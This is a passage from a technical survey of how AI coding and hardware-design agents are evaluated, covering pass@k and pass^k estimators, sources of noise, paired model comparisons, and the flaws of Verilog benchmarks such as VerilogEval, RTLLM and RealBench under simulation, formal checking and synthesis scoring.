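This is the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt passes. For example, if two of three attempts pass, only one of the three possible pairs has two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 1/3. Squaring the pass rate instead gives 4/9. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut is too high on average, whereas the similar shortcut for pass@k is too low.

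Pass@k needs one success and pass^k needs k. The appendix of *Don't Pass@k* describes an intermediate measure, G-Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least a chosen share of k attempts pass:

```text
G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)
```

The sum includes every number of passes j that meets the threshold. In ChiProgramBench, at least two of three attempts passed in 36 of 216 groups, or 16.7%. A related measure, mG-Pass@k, averages the result over thresholds from 50% to 100%, so the score doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff.

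The gap between pass@k and pass^k varies widely between benchmarks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tests how fast agents can operate a computer, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests them on planning and optimization problems.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | At least one passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cua-speedrun, one model | 5 | 44 of 50 (88%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| ChiProgramBench, six models | 3 | 43 of 216 (20%) | 23 of 216 (11%) |
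| ORAgentBench, one model | 3 | 47 of 107 (44%) | 14 of 107 (13%) |

One attempt usually shows whether the model can do a computer task, but the model also failed at least once on most of the optimization problems it solved.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k treat attempts at a given task as independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. The clustering in ChiProgramBench is compatible with independence, because each attempt at an easy task has a high chance of passing, so all three tend to pass. Independence would fail if, for example, a server stored the model's first answer and returned it twice more. The extra attempts would then add no information, and pass@3 would equal pass@1.

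The formulas also assume that earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. An agent that finds its old notes or half-finished code has an advantage it lacked on its first attempt. ChiProgramBench starts every attempt with only the public task files and an empty submission folder. It also keeps the agent and the reference circuit in separate isolated environments (containers) with no outside network access.

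The settings must stay fixed, including limits on time and length. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, raised the length limit for solutions to mathematics problems, and pass@64 changed by more than fifty points. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit, even if it was close to finishing. In ChiProgramBench's function-guided setting, Kimi K3.1 Pro's median working time was 6.0 hours, equal to the limit, so more time might have changed its score. The software around the model also affects results. GPT-6-Astra worked in OpenAI's Codex and the other five models in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the scores compare combinations of model and software.

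A claim about hardware design in general also requires assuming that the tasks represent a wider population. Gou and colleagues chose their 18 circuits deliberately and cut one down because the full version was too large for open-source tools to verify. Agents may also remember the public source code of some circuits. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks.

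### Noise from attempts and noise from tasks

A pass@1 score would change if the same model tried the same tasks again, because the attempts would turn out differently. It would also change with a new set of similar tasks, because some sets are easier than others. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two sources of noise. For M tasks with N attempts at each,

```text
variance of the score = V / M + W / (M · N)
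standard error = √(variance of the score)
```

V is the variance in the true chance of success across tasks. W is the average across tasks of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt at a task whose chance of success is p. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

If the chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 20 tasks, one attempt at each gives a standard error of 11.2 percentage points, 20 attempts at each give 6.8 points, and unlimited attempts would still give 6.5. When the total number of attempts is limited, it is therefore usually better to spread them over more tasks. A hundred attempts give a standard error of 7.6 points when divided evenly among 20 tasks, but 5.0 points with one attempt at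 each of 100 tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated this case with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The average score was 48.25%, with an estimated standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

The same mistake is easy to make with ChiProgramBench, which has 648 attempts but only 18 circuits. The table gives three standard errors for its overall pass@1 of 15.7%.

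| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| New attempts at the same tasks | 0.7 points |
| All 648 attempts treated as separate tasks | 1.4 points |
| New tasks of the same kind | at least 3.0 points |

The first row uses W = pass@1 − pass^2. Pass^2 is 12.7% here, so W is about 0.031, and dividing it by 648 gives the variance. For the last row, seven circuits had no full pass from any model, so all 102 passes came from the other 11. Even if those 11 had been equally easy, the difference between them and the seven unsolved circuits alone would give a standard error of 3.0 points.

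Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on 500 software repair tasks. They ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each, for 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The open model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The usual formula for one attempt at each of 500 tasks gives a higher figure, 2.1 points, because it also includes noise from the choice of tasks, which didn't change between these runs.

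Small improvements are therefore hard to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. These numbers match a standard calculation. If runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points takes about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / d² runs of each system, so halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

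Measures with a larger k can be very noisy when there are few attempts. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased pass^k estimate for a single task:

```text
variance = Σ C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) · (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k))
```

The sum runs from r = 1 to k, where r is the number of attempts shared by two randomly chosen groups of k. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k. For a model with a 20% chance of passing, an estimate of pass@3 from five samples has a standard deviation of 36 percentage points on one task, which averaging over many tasks reduces.

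### Comparing two models

With one attempt at each of M tasks, the standard error of a score P is √(P(1 − P)/M), and a simple 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of P. This interval is unreliable near 0 and 100%. GLM-5.3 failed every black-box task, which gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 0%, but failing on 18 circuits doesn't prove that the model would fail on every other circuit.

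The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error for that true rate:

```text
( P + z²/2M ± z · √( P(1 − P)/M + z²/4M² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/M ),   z = 1.96
```

A model that fails 18 tasks with one attempt at each gets an interval from 0 to 17.6%.

Suppose models A and B each make one attempt at the same 160 tasks, about as many as HumanEval has. A passes 104 (65%) and B passes 88 (55%).

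| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| A fails | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Total | 88 | 72 | 160 |

A's Wilson interval is 57.3–72.0% and B's is 47.3–62.5%. If the models had attempted two separate sets of 160 tasks, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 5.4 points and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 20.7. Because that interval includes zero, we could not call A better.

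Because the tasks are the same, most of the noise from their difficulty cancels out. Both models pass 80 tasks and both fail 48, and these tasks say nothing about which model is better. The other 32 split 24 to 8 in A's favour. The paired standard error is

```text
√( ( (24 + 8)/160 − ((24 − 8)/160)² ) / 160 ) = 0.034
```

or 3.4 points, and the interval for the difference is 3.2 to 16.8 points. Matching this precision with separate sets would take 400 tasks for each model. McNemar's test asks how often a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur if each of the 32 tasks were equally likely to favour either model. The answer is 0.7%.

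*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* used McNemar's test to compare prompts because every prompt was tested on the same 164 problems. When there are several attempts per task, the usual method is to average each task's attempts, then compare the averages task by task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one system led by an average of 0.054 after a single run. Its lead on one task was 0.300, which added 0.060 to the five-task average, more than the entire overall lead. Rerunning each system three times still left only five pairs to compare.

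Gou and colleagues also compared results by task using a paired bootstrap, in which they repeatedly drew 18 tasks at random from their 18, allowing repeats and keeping all attempts at a task together. Function guidance raised the average share of tests passed, weighted by test length in clock cycles, by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 8.4. Three circuits accounted for the whole gain. Using the same method, they found no clear difference between GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in average reward, a score that also includes the efficiency of passing designs.

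### Two quantities called pass@1

Many papers report pass@1 as the share of tasks solved with one greedy answer each. Others draw many samples per task at a higher temperature and average the results. These methods estimate different quantities, so their results can differ even with unlimited tasks.

A greedy score measures how often a model's default answer is right, which can be higher or lower than the average pass rate of its random samples. Suppose a model can write only three programs for a task. Greedy decoding always produces the first, while ordinary sampling produces it 40% of the time and each of the other two 30% of the time. If only the first program is correct, greedy decoding passes, but only 40% of random samples do. If the first is wrong and the other two are correct, greedy decoding fails and 60% of random samples pass.

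Pass@1 scores from sampling and from greedy decoding can differ widely. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same agent software. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reports both kinds of score as pass@1. It used greedy decoding for four models, but the fifth, o3-mini, runs only at temperature 1. Scoring one random answer per task gives the same expected score as averaging over many, but with more noise.

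Greedy decoding doesn't eliminate noise between runs in practice. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, ran one model twice at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, compare a single greedy answer to a coin toss and argue that pass@k tracks a model more steadily during training. They measured how consistently HumanEval scores rose during training, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if every later version scores higher. Switching from pass@1 to pass@16 raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.37 for their smallest model and from 0.27 to 0.61 for the middle one, but left the largest at about 0.37. Some of the gain may come from using more samples, which would also make an averaged pass@1 steadier.

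### A Bayesian estimate and the case for plain averages

The Bayesian method in *Don't Pass@k*, first posted in October 2025, begins with a prior, a distribution that describes what is known about a model's chance of success before the test, and updates it with the results. The paper mainly uses a uniform prior, which treats every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. After c passes in N attempts, the estimate for a task is (c + 1)/(N + 2). The average over M tasks and its uncertainty are

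```text
estimate = average of m,   where m = (c + 1)/(N + 2) for each task
standard deviation = √( Σ m(1 − m) / (N + 3) ) / M
```

Three passes in three attempts give an estimate of 80%, and zero passes in three give 20%. The method can also handle graded answers and use an older version's results as the prior for a new version.

The authors first tested it on 11 simulated models, each with a known chance of success on 30 questions. The Bayesian ranking approached the true order with fewer attempts than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. But similar models remained hard to separate. With 80 attempts per question, two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% came out in the right order only 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 attempts per question.

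They then tested 20 real models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts at each problem. For 11 of these models, they measured how many attempts it took for the ranking to match the final one and stay the same.

| Competition | Bayesian estimate | Best pass@k with k above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 attempts | 69.5 attempts |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 attempts | 48.5 attempts |

On a third competition, AIME 2025, the ranking often did not settle within 80 attempts. When all 20 models were included, the ranking did not settle for any of the four competitions.

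These results support plain averages as much as the Bayesian estimate. If every model gets the same number of attempts, N, the uniform prior turns an average a into (1 + N·a)/(N + 2), which never changes the order of two models. The paper proves this, and its "final" ranking is the order of the plain averages over 80 attempts. Pass@8 measures something else, so it could give a different order even with unlimited attempts. The comparison on real models therefore shows how quickly each measure reproduces a pass@1 ranking.

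Plain averages are also unbiased for any number of attempts, while a uniform prior pulls scores towards 50%, and does so strongly when there are only three attempts. The formula would raise pass@1 across the 216 groups in ChiProgramBench from 15.7% to 29.4%, because each of the 173 groups with no passes would count as 20%. Its 95% interval would run from about 27% to 32%, well above the observed rate. With 80 attempts per group and the same average, the estimate would be 16.6%. A prior fitted to the results of all the tasks, as Verine and colleagues use, can account for a benchmark where most tasks are hard.

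The Bayesian method gives a sensible uncertainty estimate when a model passes or fails every attempt, where the simple standard error is zero. *Don't Pass@k* also advises against naming a winner when two intervals overlap. This cautious rule can miss real differences. For example, the Wilson intervals of A and B overlap, but the paired comparison finds a difference between them.

### Unit tests counted as attempts

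The mistake that Jiang and colleagues reported in August 2026, counting unit tests as attempts, makes the score depend on the length of the test suite. For a program that passes 4 of 10 tests, the supposed pass@5 is

```text
1 − C(6, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 0.976
```

The calculation gives the chance that five randomly chosen tests include at least one that the program passes, so even a badly broken program can score close to 1. A program that passes 40 of 100 tests scores 0.927. A program that passes 2 of 5 tests has the same 40% pass rate but scores 1.000, because the only possible group of five includes a pass.

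The paper's main benchmark is synthetic, with randomly generated results for three imaginary agents and eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The mistaken formula gave the agents pass@5 scores of 0.959 to 0.975, while the correct one gave 0 to 0.125. The gap depends on how Jiang and colleagues generated the data, and the order of the agents didn't reverse. They write that current benchmarks make this mistake, but they demonstrate it only in their own software, CodeBench, and don't name another benchmark that makes it.

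They also ran a small test on real software repairs, in which Claude Code made one attempt at each of five tasks. Its programs passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests but solved only one task, for a pass@1 of 20%. With so few tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for pass@1 runs from 4% to 62%.

Jiang and colleagues call the corrected measure reliability@k, but it is ordinary pass@k. An agent that passes each task half the time would score 97% on reliability@5 and 3% on pass^5.

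## VerilogEval, RTLLM and what a pass in simulation proves

Pass@k depends only on the number of attempts and the number of passes, so hardware researchers could adopt the formula unchanged. Deciding whether a circuit should pass is harder, because a testbench can accept a faulty design or reject a correct one.

### From Python functions to Verilog modules

Researchers at NVIDIA released VerilogEval in November 2023. Its 156 problems come from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog through short exercises. People wrote the descriptions in VerilogEval-human, while GPT-3.5 generated those in VerilogEval-machine from the solutions. GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 43.5% on the human set and 60.0% on the machine set. *Revisiting VerilogEval* (Pinckney, Batten and colleagues, 2024) notes that the machine descriptions can be more detailed than those engineers use in practice, and tests models only on the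 human set.

The benchmark scores a sample by simulating the generated module and a reference solution on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Nobody has to work out the correct outputs in advance, but any mistake in the reference affects the scoring.

The original VerilogEval tasks were code completion, in which the model received a description as a Verilog comment, followed by the first lines of the module. In version 2, Pinckney and colleagues added a specification-to-RTL format, in which the model answers a question by writing the whole module. They also revised 14 problems, allowed up to three solved examples in the prompt, and sorted failures by cause, such as a missing module or the wrong kind of reset. They dropped the pass@5 and pass@10 scores reported in the first version and kept only pass@1, because a programmer using a coding assistant usually asks for one answer. When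 they retested GPT-4, its score fell from 43.5% to 41.6%, mostly because of small changes to line breaks and punctuation in the prompts.

The RTLLM benchmark covers somewhat larger circuits. Its second version has 50 designs by human engineers, including clock dividers, state machines and short pipelines. *TuRTLe* (Garcia-Gasulla, Kestor and colleagues, 2025) describes RTLLM as assessing power, speed and area as well as correct behaviour.

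*RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares these benchmarks with 60 modules from real open-source designs. The table gives averages per task. Line coverage is the share of the reference's lines that the testbench executes.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Lines of code | Submodules | Lines of description | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval-human | 156 | 15.8 | 0 | 5.7 | 99.7% |
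| VerilogEval v2 | 156 | 16.1 | 0 | 16.5 | 99.7% |
| RTLLM v2 | 50 | 46.1 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 96.0% |
| RealBench modules | 60 | 241.2 | 1.6 | 197.3 | 100% |

The running-total circuit with an adder and a register takes 13 lines, slightly fewer than an average VerilogEval solution, but it has two submodules and VerilogEval solutions have none. A model can therefore get a perfect score on VerilogEval without connecting two modules.

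### Scores near the maximum

VerilogEval scores have more than doubled since 2023. NVIDIA's *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* reports results for models from 2026, with ten attempts at each problem. *EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that searches for a working design. The table also includes Yin and colleagues' test of GPT-5, published in August 2026.

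| Model or system | Benchmark | What counts as solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | VerilogEval-human | One attempt | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | VerilogEval v2 | One attempt | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | VerilogEval-human | One attempt | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VerilogEval-human | One attempt | 90.8% |
| GPT-5 | VerilogEval, code completion | Any of five attempts | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with search | VerilogEval v2 | Any of up to 300 candidates | 98.1% |
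| DeepSeek-R1 with search | RTLLM v2 | Any of up to 300 candidates | 92.0% |

The last two scores are closer to pass@300 than to pass@1. Hsin and colleagues' system runs each candidate on a testbench, revises it using the results, and stops when a design passes or the limit is reached. Without this search, 300 independent samples from the same model solved 95.5% of VerilogEval v2 and 86.0% of RTLLM v2. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 76.0% of the RTLLM problems with 15 samples and the same share with 300.

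A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve so many of its problems that few are left to distinguish them. On a benchmark of 156 problems, each problem counts for 0.64 percentage points, so scores of 95.5% and 98.1% differ by only four problems. If a model attempts each problem once and solves 95% of them, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points.

*VERI-SURE* (Liu, Zhou and Jiang, 2026) added 53 tasks to VerilogEval v2, including communication controllers and more advanced arithmetic. GPT-5.2 solved 76.6% of the combined set in one attempt. It solved 94.1% of the problems rated easy but 59.7% of those rated hard.

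### Faulty problems

Yin and colleagues gave GPT-5 five attempts at each VerilogEval problem. The model alone solved 146 of 156. MAGE, a system of cooperating agents using the same model, also solved 146, and Yin's own method solved 149. They then judged seven problems to be faulty. In Problem 62, for example, the signal that selects between two inputs works differently in the reference and testbench than in the description.

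| System | All 156 problems | Without the seven faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 146 | 146 of 149 |
| MAGE with GPT-5 | 146 | 144 of 149 |
| Yin and colleagues' method with GPT-5 | 149 | 149 of 149 |

GPT-5 on its own passed none of the faulty problems, while MAGE passed two. A design can pass a faulty problem by repeating the reference's mistake or by happening to match its interpretation of an ambiguous description. The two systems had the same overall score even though GPT-5 solved two more of the sound problems, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

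The perfect score in the last row needs some caution, because the seven problems Yin and colleagues removed were exactly the seven their method had failed. Their judgement has some independent support, since Hsin and colleagues had already corrected four of the seven (Problems 53, 62, 93 and 104) for their own version of the benchmark.

Faulty problems limit the score a model can reach. If seven of 156 problems reject every correct design, a model that solves all the others scores 95.5%. Faulty problems also make the differences between good models look smaller. Suppose one model solves 90% of the sound problems and another solves 99%, so the first fails ten times as often. Their measured scores would be 86.0% and 94.6%, and the first would appear to fail only 2.6 times as often.

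For Claude Opus 4.6, 4.2% of all attempts were wrong answers to problems that the model never solved in ten tries. NVIDIA attributes failures of this kind to gaps in a model's knowledge, but faulty problems may explain some of them. Seven problems that no correct design could pass would on their own account for 4.5% of attempts.

Ambiguous descriptions can instead make a model's coding look unreliable when it isn't. Problem 63 asks for a shift register, a circuit that moves its bits along by one place in each cycle, but Hsin and colleagues found that the description left the direction unclear. A model that chose each direction half the time, and always coded the chosen direction correctly, would have a pass@1 of 50% on this problem and a pass@5 of 97%. Liu and colleagues found that 10 of their agent system's 13 genuine failures involved timing, usually because the description didn't fully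 determine the intended behaviour.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found faults in the reference designs of six more VerilogEval problems and six RTLLM problems. One RTLLM reference, a divider, failed its own testbench in the simulator Icarus Verilog but passed in other simulators. Together, the three groups list 25 different VerilogEval problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Many of these faults wouldn't make a correct design fail. For example, the faults in the six VerilogEval problems above affect synthesis rather than simulation.

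### Wrong designs that pass

Jin and colleagues took GPT-4-Turbo's solutions to RTLLM v2 that had passed the testbench and checked each for formal equivalence to the reference. Of these, 44.2% failed. The model's pass@1 in simulation was 51.3%, so if the same proportion applies, only about 29% of its attempts were equivalent to the reference.

Some of RTLLM's testbenches never execute parts of the reference design, so they can miss errors there. For RealBench, Jin and colleagues wrote testbenches that execute every line of every reference design, but some wrong designs still passed.

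| Model | RealBench modules, pass@1 in simulation | Pass@1 with formal checking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o with diagrams | 13.5% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| o1-preview | 13.3% | 13.3% |

More than half of the GPT-4-Turbo designs that passed simulation failed the formal check, but almost none of DeepSeek-R1's did. The size of the error depends on the model, so subtracting a fixed percentage from every simulation score wouldn't correct it. Formal checking also moved o1-preview ahead of GPT-4o with diagrams, but that change in order is weak evidence because o1-preview made only one attempt at each of the 60 tasks, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points.

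Line coverage shows which lines ran, but not whether they ran with the inputs that expose a mistake. Suppose a task asks for the absolute value of a signed 16-bit number. Such numbers range from −32,768 to 32,767, so the specification requires an input of −32,768 to give 32,767, the largest value available.

```verilog
// Reference
assign y = (x == 16'h8000) ? 16'h7FFF : (x[15] ? -x : x);

// Generated design
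assign y = x[15] ? -x : x;
```

Here `16'h8000` represents −32,768, `16'h7FFF` represents 32,767, and `x[15]` is 1 for negative numbers. The generated design is right for every input except −32,768, which it leaves unchanged because 32,768 doesn't fit. The reference is a single line, so a testbench that tests only the input 5 has 100% line coverage. If the engineer had put the special case on its own line, full line coverage would have required testing −32,768, and that test would have exposed the mistake.

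The generated design can also contain lines with no counterpart in the reference. A model might add a special case that the specification doesn't ask for, and a testbench could execute all of the reference without triggering that case.

Random inputs help, but they can easily miss rare errors. If a design is wrong for a fraction q of its inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the error is

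```text
(1 − q)^n
```

For the absolute-value circuit, q is 1/65,536, so 1,000 random tests would miss the error 98.5% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would require about 196,000 tests. Testing all 65,536 values would be quicker, but exhaustive testing is impractical for a circuit with two 32-bit inputs, which have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations.

Hsin and colleagues generate stronger tests by trying every value of control inputs up to 8 bits wide. For wide data inputs, they combine random numbers with special values such as zero, the maximum, and alternating ones and zeros. None of those three examples is −32,768, so the error could still go unnoticed.

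Weak tests cause the same problem in software. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval for the same problems. GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed the original tests was wrong.

### Correct designs that fail

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to open-source Python projects. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

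They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. For example, a test might call a helper function by a name the task never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description didn't ask for.

About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If none of them could be solved, a perfect model would score 83.6%. According to OpenAI, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the flaws could explain much of the slowdown. The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, and the other 362 may have fewer faults. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

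Hardware tests can reject correct designs because of timing. For example, a specification might allow a circuit to raise its "valid" flag in either of two cycles, while the testbench accepts only the later one. Formal equivalence checking doesn't solve this problem. If the reference design raises the flag in the later cycle, a strict checker will reject every design that raises it in the earlier one.

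A checker can also reject a design over inputs that never occur. For example, a circuit that displays a digit from 0 to 9 needs a four-bit input, which can also represent the numbers 10 to 15. One design might leave the display blank for those numbers while another shows a meaningless pattern. Both are acceptable if the input is always a digit, but they aren't equivalent. An engineer can tell the checker to ignore inputs above 9, but only if the specification makes clear that they can't occur.

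References with undefined outputs, several of which Hsin and colleagues found in VerilogEval v2, cause similar trouble. A synthesis tool can replace an undefined output with either 0 or 1. Jin and colleagues compare designs after synthesis, so a generated design could fail because its output differs from the value substituted in the reference.

Some of the 44.2% of GPT-4-Turbo's passing designs that failed the formal check may therefore have been acceptable, but Jin and colleagues don't report how many. If the references are correct, 44.2% is an upper limit on the share of passing designs with real errors. Strict equivalence may be fairer on RealBench, where the specifications are much more detailed. All of o1-preview's passing designs and nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's were equivalent to the references, so matching them exactly was possible on those tasks.

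### Scoring the circuit after synthesis

Two equivalent designs can differ greatly in size and speed. In VerilogEval's Problem 30, the circuit counts the 1s in a wide input. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that several models wrote a loop that checked each bit and added 1 if it was set. The reference solution adds the bits together. Both give the right count, but the check adds 256 selection circuits and makes the design much larger.

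In a study from March 2026, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, measured this kind of difference. They tested 32 models on 155 VerilogEval tasks and 47 RTLLM tasks, with five attempts at each, for 32,320 attempts in all. A design had to be valid Verilog, go through synthesis and pass its testbench. They then compared its area, delay and warnings with those of the reference:

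```text
cost  = 0.5 · (area / reference area)
      + 0.5 · (delay / reference delay)
      + 0.1 · (warnings beyond the reference's)

score = 100 / cost, up to a maximum of 100
```

Delay is the time a signal takes to travel the slowest path in the circuit. A design that is 20% larger and 10% slower than the reference, with one extra warning, has a cost of 1.25 and a score of 80. A design that fails any of the three checks scores 0.

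Fu and colleagues averaged each model's best score out of five on every task, weighting complex tasks up to 24 times as heavily as simple ones. The share of tasks solved in five attempts was on average 7.5 points higher than this quality score, with a largest gap of 14.9 points. They conclude that simulation overstates how ready the designs are for use in hardware.

However, the paper's figures suggest that much of the gap between the share of tasks solved and the quality score comes from the weighting. The share solved counts every task equally, while the quality score gives more weight to complex tasks, which models solve less often. The paper also reports the share solved using the quality score's weights.

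| Model | Tasks solved, equal weights | Tasks solved, weighted by complexity | Quality score, weighted by complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.5% | 40.9% | 39.6 |

With the same weights, the gap shrinks from 13.9 to 3.9 points for GPT-4.1 and from 14.9 to 1.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across all 32 models, it averages about 1 point. The comparison is still imperfect because the quality score leaves out 26 tasks whose references couldn't be used for scoring.

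Quality still affects the rankings. GPT-5.4-Pro was ninth by tasks solved but second by quality. Weighting all tasks equally moved no model more than three places in the quality ranking, so the weighting alone doesn't explain the seven-place difference.

Only 195 of the 32,320 attempts (0.6%) were valid Verilog that the synthesis tool rejected. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also found that most designs that passed simulation could be synthesized. For DeepSeek-R1, requiring synthesis lowered pass@1 from 79.7% to 79.0% on VerilogEval v2 and from 67.8% to 63.3% on RTLLM v2.

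Scoring a model on its best attempt rather than its average attempt often made a larger difference. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest quality score, 85.1, when Fu and colleagues counted its best attempt at each task, but it averaged 78.5 per attempt. GPT-5-Mini's score was 46.6 for its best attempts and 24.5 on average. The per-attempt averages are comparable to pass@1.

### Why benchmarks still use simulation

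Formal checking becomes much harder as circuits grow. A circuit with 100 one-bit registers has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. Formal tools don't examine each state separately, but the work can still grow very quickly. Jin and colleagues recommend formal checking but note that it is slow on large designs. Simulation also takes longer on a large circuit, but the tester can decide how many cycles to run.

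A formal tool may not give an answer, even on small circuits. The agent system of Liu and colleagues uses one to check combinational logic, and the tool gave no result in 4 of 30 runs because of time limits, unsupported code or an inconclusive answer. A benchmark that relied only on formal checking would have to exclude these designs or count them as failures, even though some might be correct.

Simulation is also more flexible. A testbench can accept an output in either of two cycles or ignore it until a "valid" flag is set. Formal tools can handle such rules too, but someone has to state them precisely, and a plain comparison with a reference doesn't include them.

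For small modules with precise specifications, a benchmark can run the testbench first and then formally check the designs that pass, as Jin and colleagues do. For larger systems, better testbenches are often more practical. Formal methods can also help find errors without deciding whether a design passes. Liu and colleagues use them to guide repairs, and removing them lowered the pass rate on hard problems from 85.1% to 73.1%. But they call a design "verified-correct" when it passes the benchmark's testbench, which doesn't prove the design correct.

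## RealBench, with modules scored alone and systems from scratch

Most tasks in RealBench, which Jin and colleagues released in July 2025, require the model to connect modules, unlike those in VerilogEval. The designs come from four open-source circuits: an SD card controller, an encoder and a decoder for the AES encryption standard, and the E203 processor core. They supply 60 module tasks, 40 of them from the processor, and each complete circuit is also a system task.

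### One module at a time, or the whole circuit

In a module task, the model receives the specification of one module and writes that module. If the module contains others, the specification also describes them and lists their ports. The tester then adds golden submodules, which are reference versions of the modules it contains, and simulates the result, so a mistake elsewhere in the circuit can't cause a failure.

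Some module tasks consist almost entirely of connections. The processor's `e203_core` module takes 704 lines of Verilog but adds only four logic cells to those of its submodules.

In a system task, the model receives the specifications of every module and writes all the modules from scratch. The testbench sends inputs to the complete circuit and checks only its external outputs. The table gives averages per task.

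| | Module tasks | System tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 60 | 4 |
| Lines of reference code | 241 | 3,537 |
| Submodules | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| Lines of specification | 197 | about 2,900 |

The four systems differ greatly in size. The module lengths that Jin and colleagues list add up to about 470 lines for the AES encoder, 790 for the AES decoder, 2,750 for the SD card controller and more than 10,000 for the processor. The longest module, the processor's 907-line instruction decoder, is longer than the entire AES encoder.

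Golden submodules protect a module from faults in the rest of the design, but they also force the model to divide the work the way the reference does. Suppose a model builds the running-total circuit by putting the register inside the adder and connecting the adder's output directly back to its input. The total is right in every cycle, so the circuit would pass as a system. Both parts would fail as separate module tasks. The adder's sum would arrive a cycle late, and the top module would have nowhere to store the total when combined with a golden adder, which has no memory. Jin and colleagues don't check the individual modules in system tasks because circuits with different internal details can behave identically from outside.

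### Zero on every system

Most of the models in the original tests were from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best module score with formal checking, passing 8 of the 60 tasks (13.3%), and no model passed a system task.

Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples per task, except from o1-preview, which they sampled once because of its cost. This makes 724 attempts at the four systems, counting GPT-4o with and without diagrams separately. The table gives the share of attempts without syntax errors.

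| Model | Module attempts without syntax errors | System attempts without syntax errors | System attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 27.0% | 0% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 28.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.9% | 41.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.4% | 16.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 31.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with diagrams | 29.3% | 38.8% | 0% |

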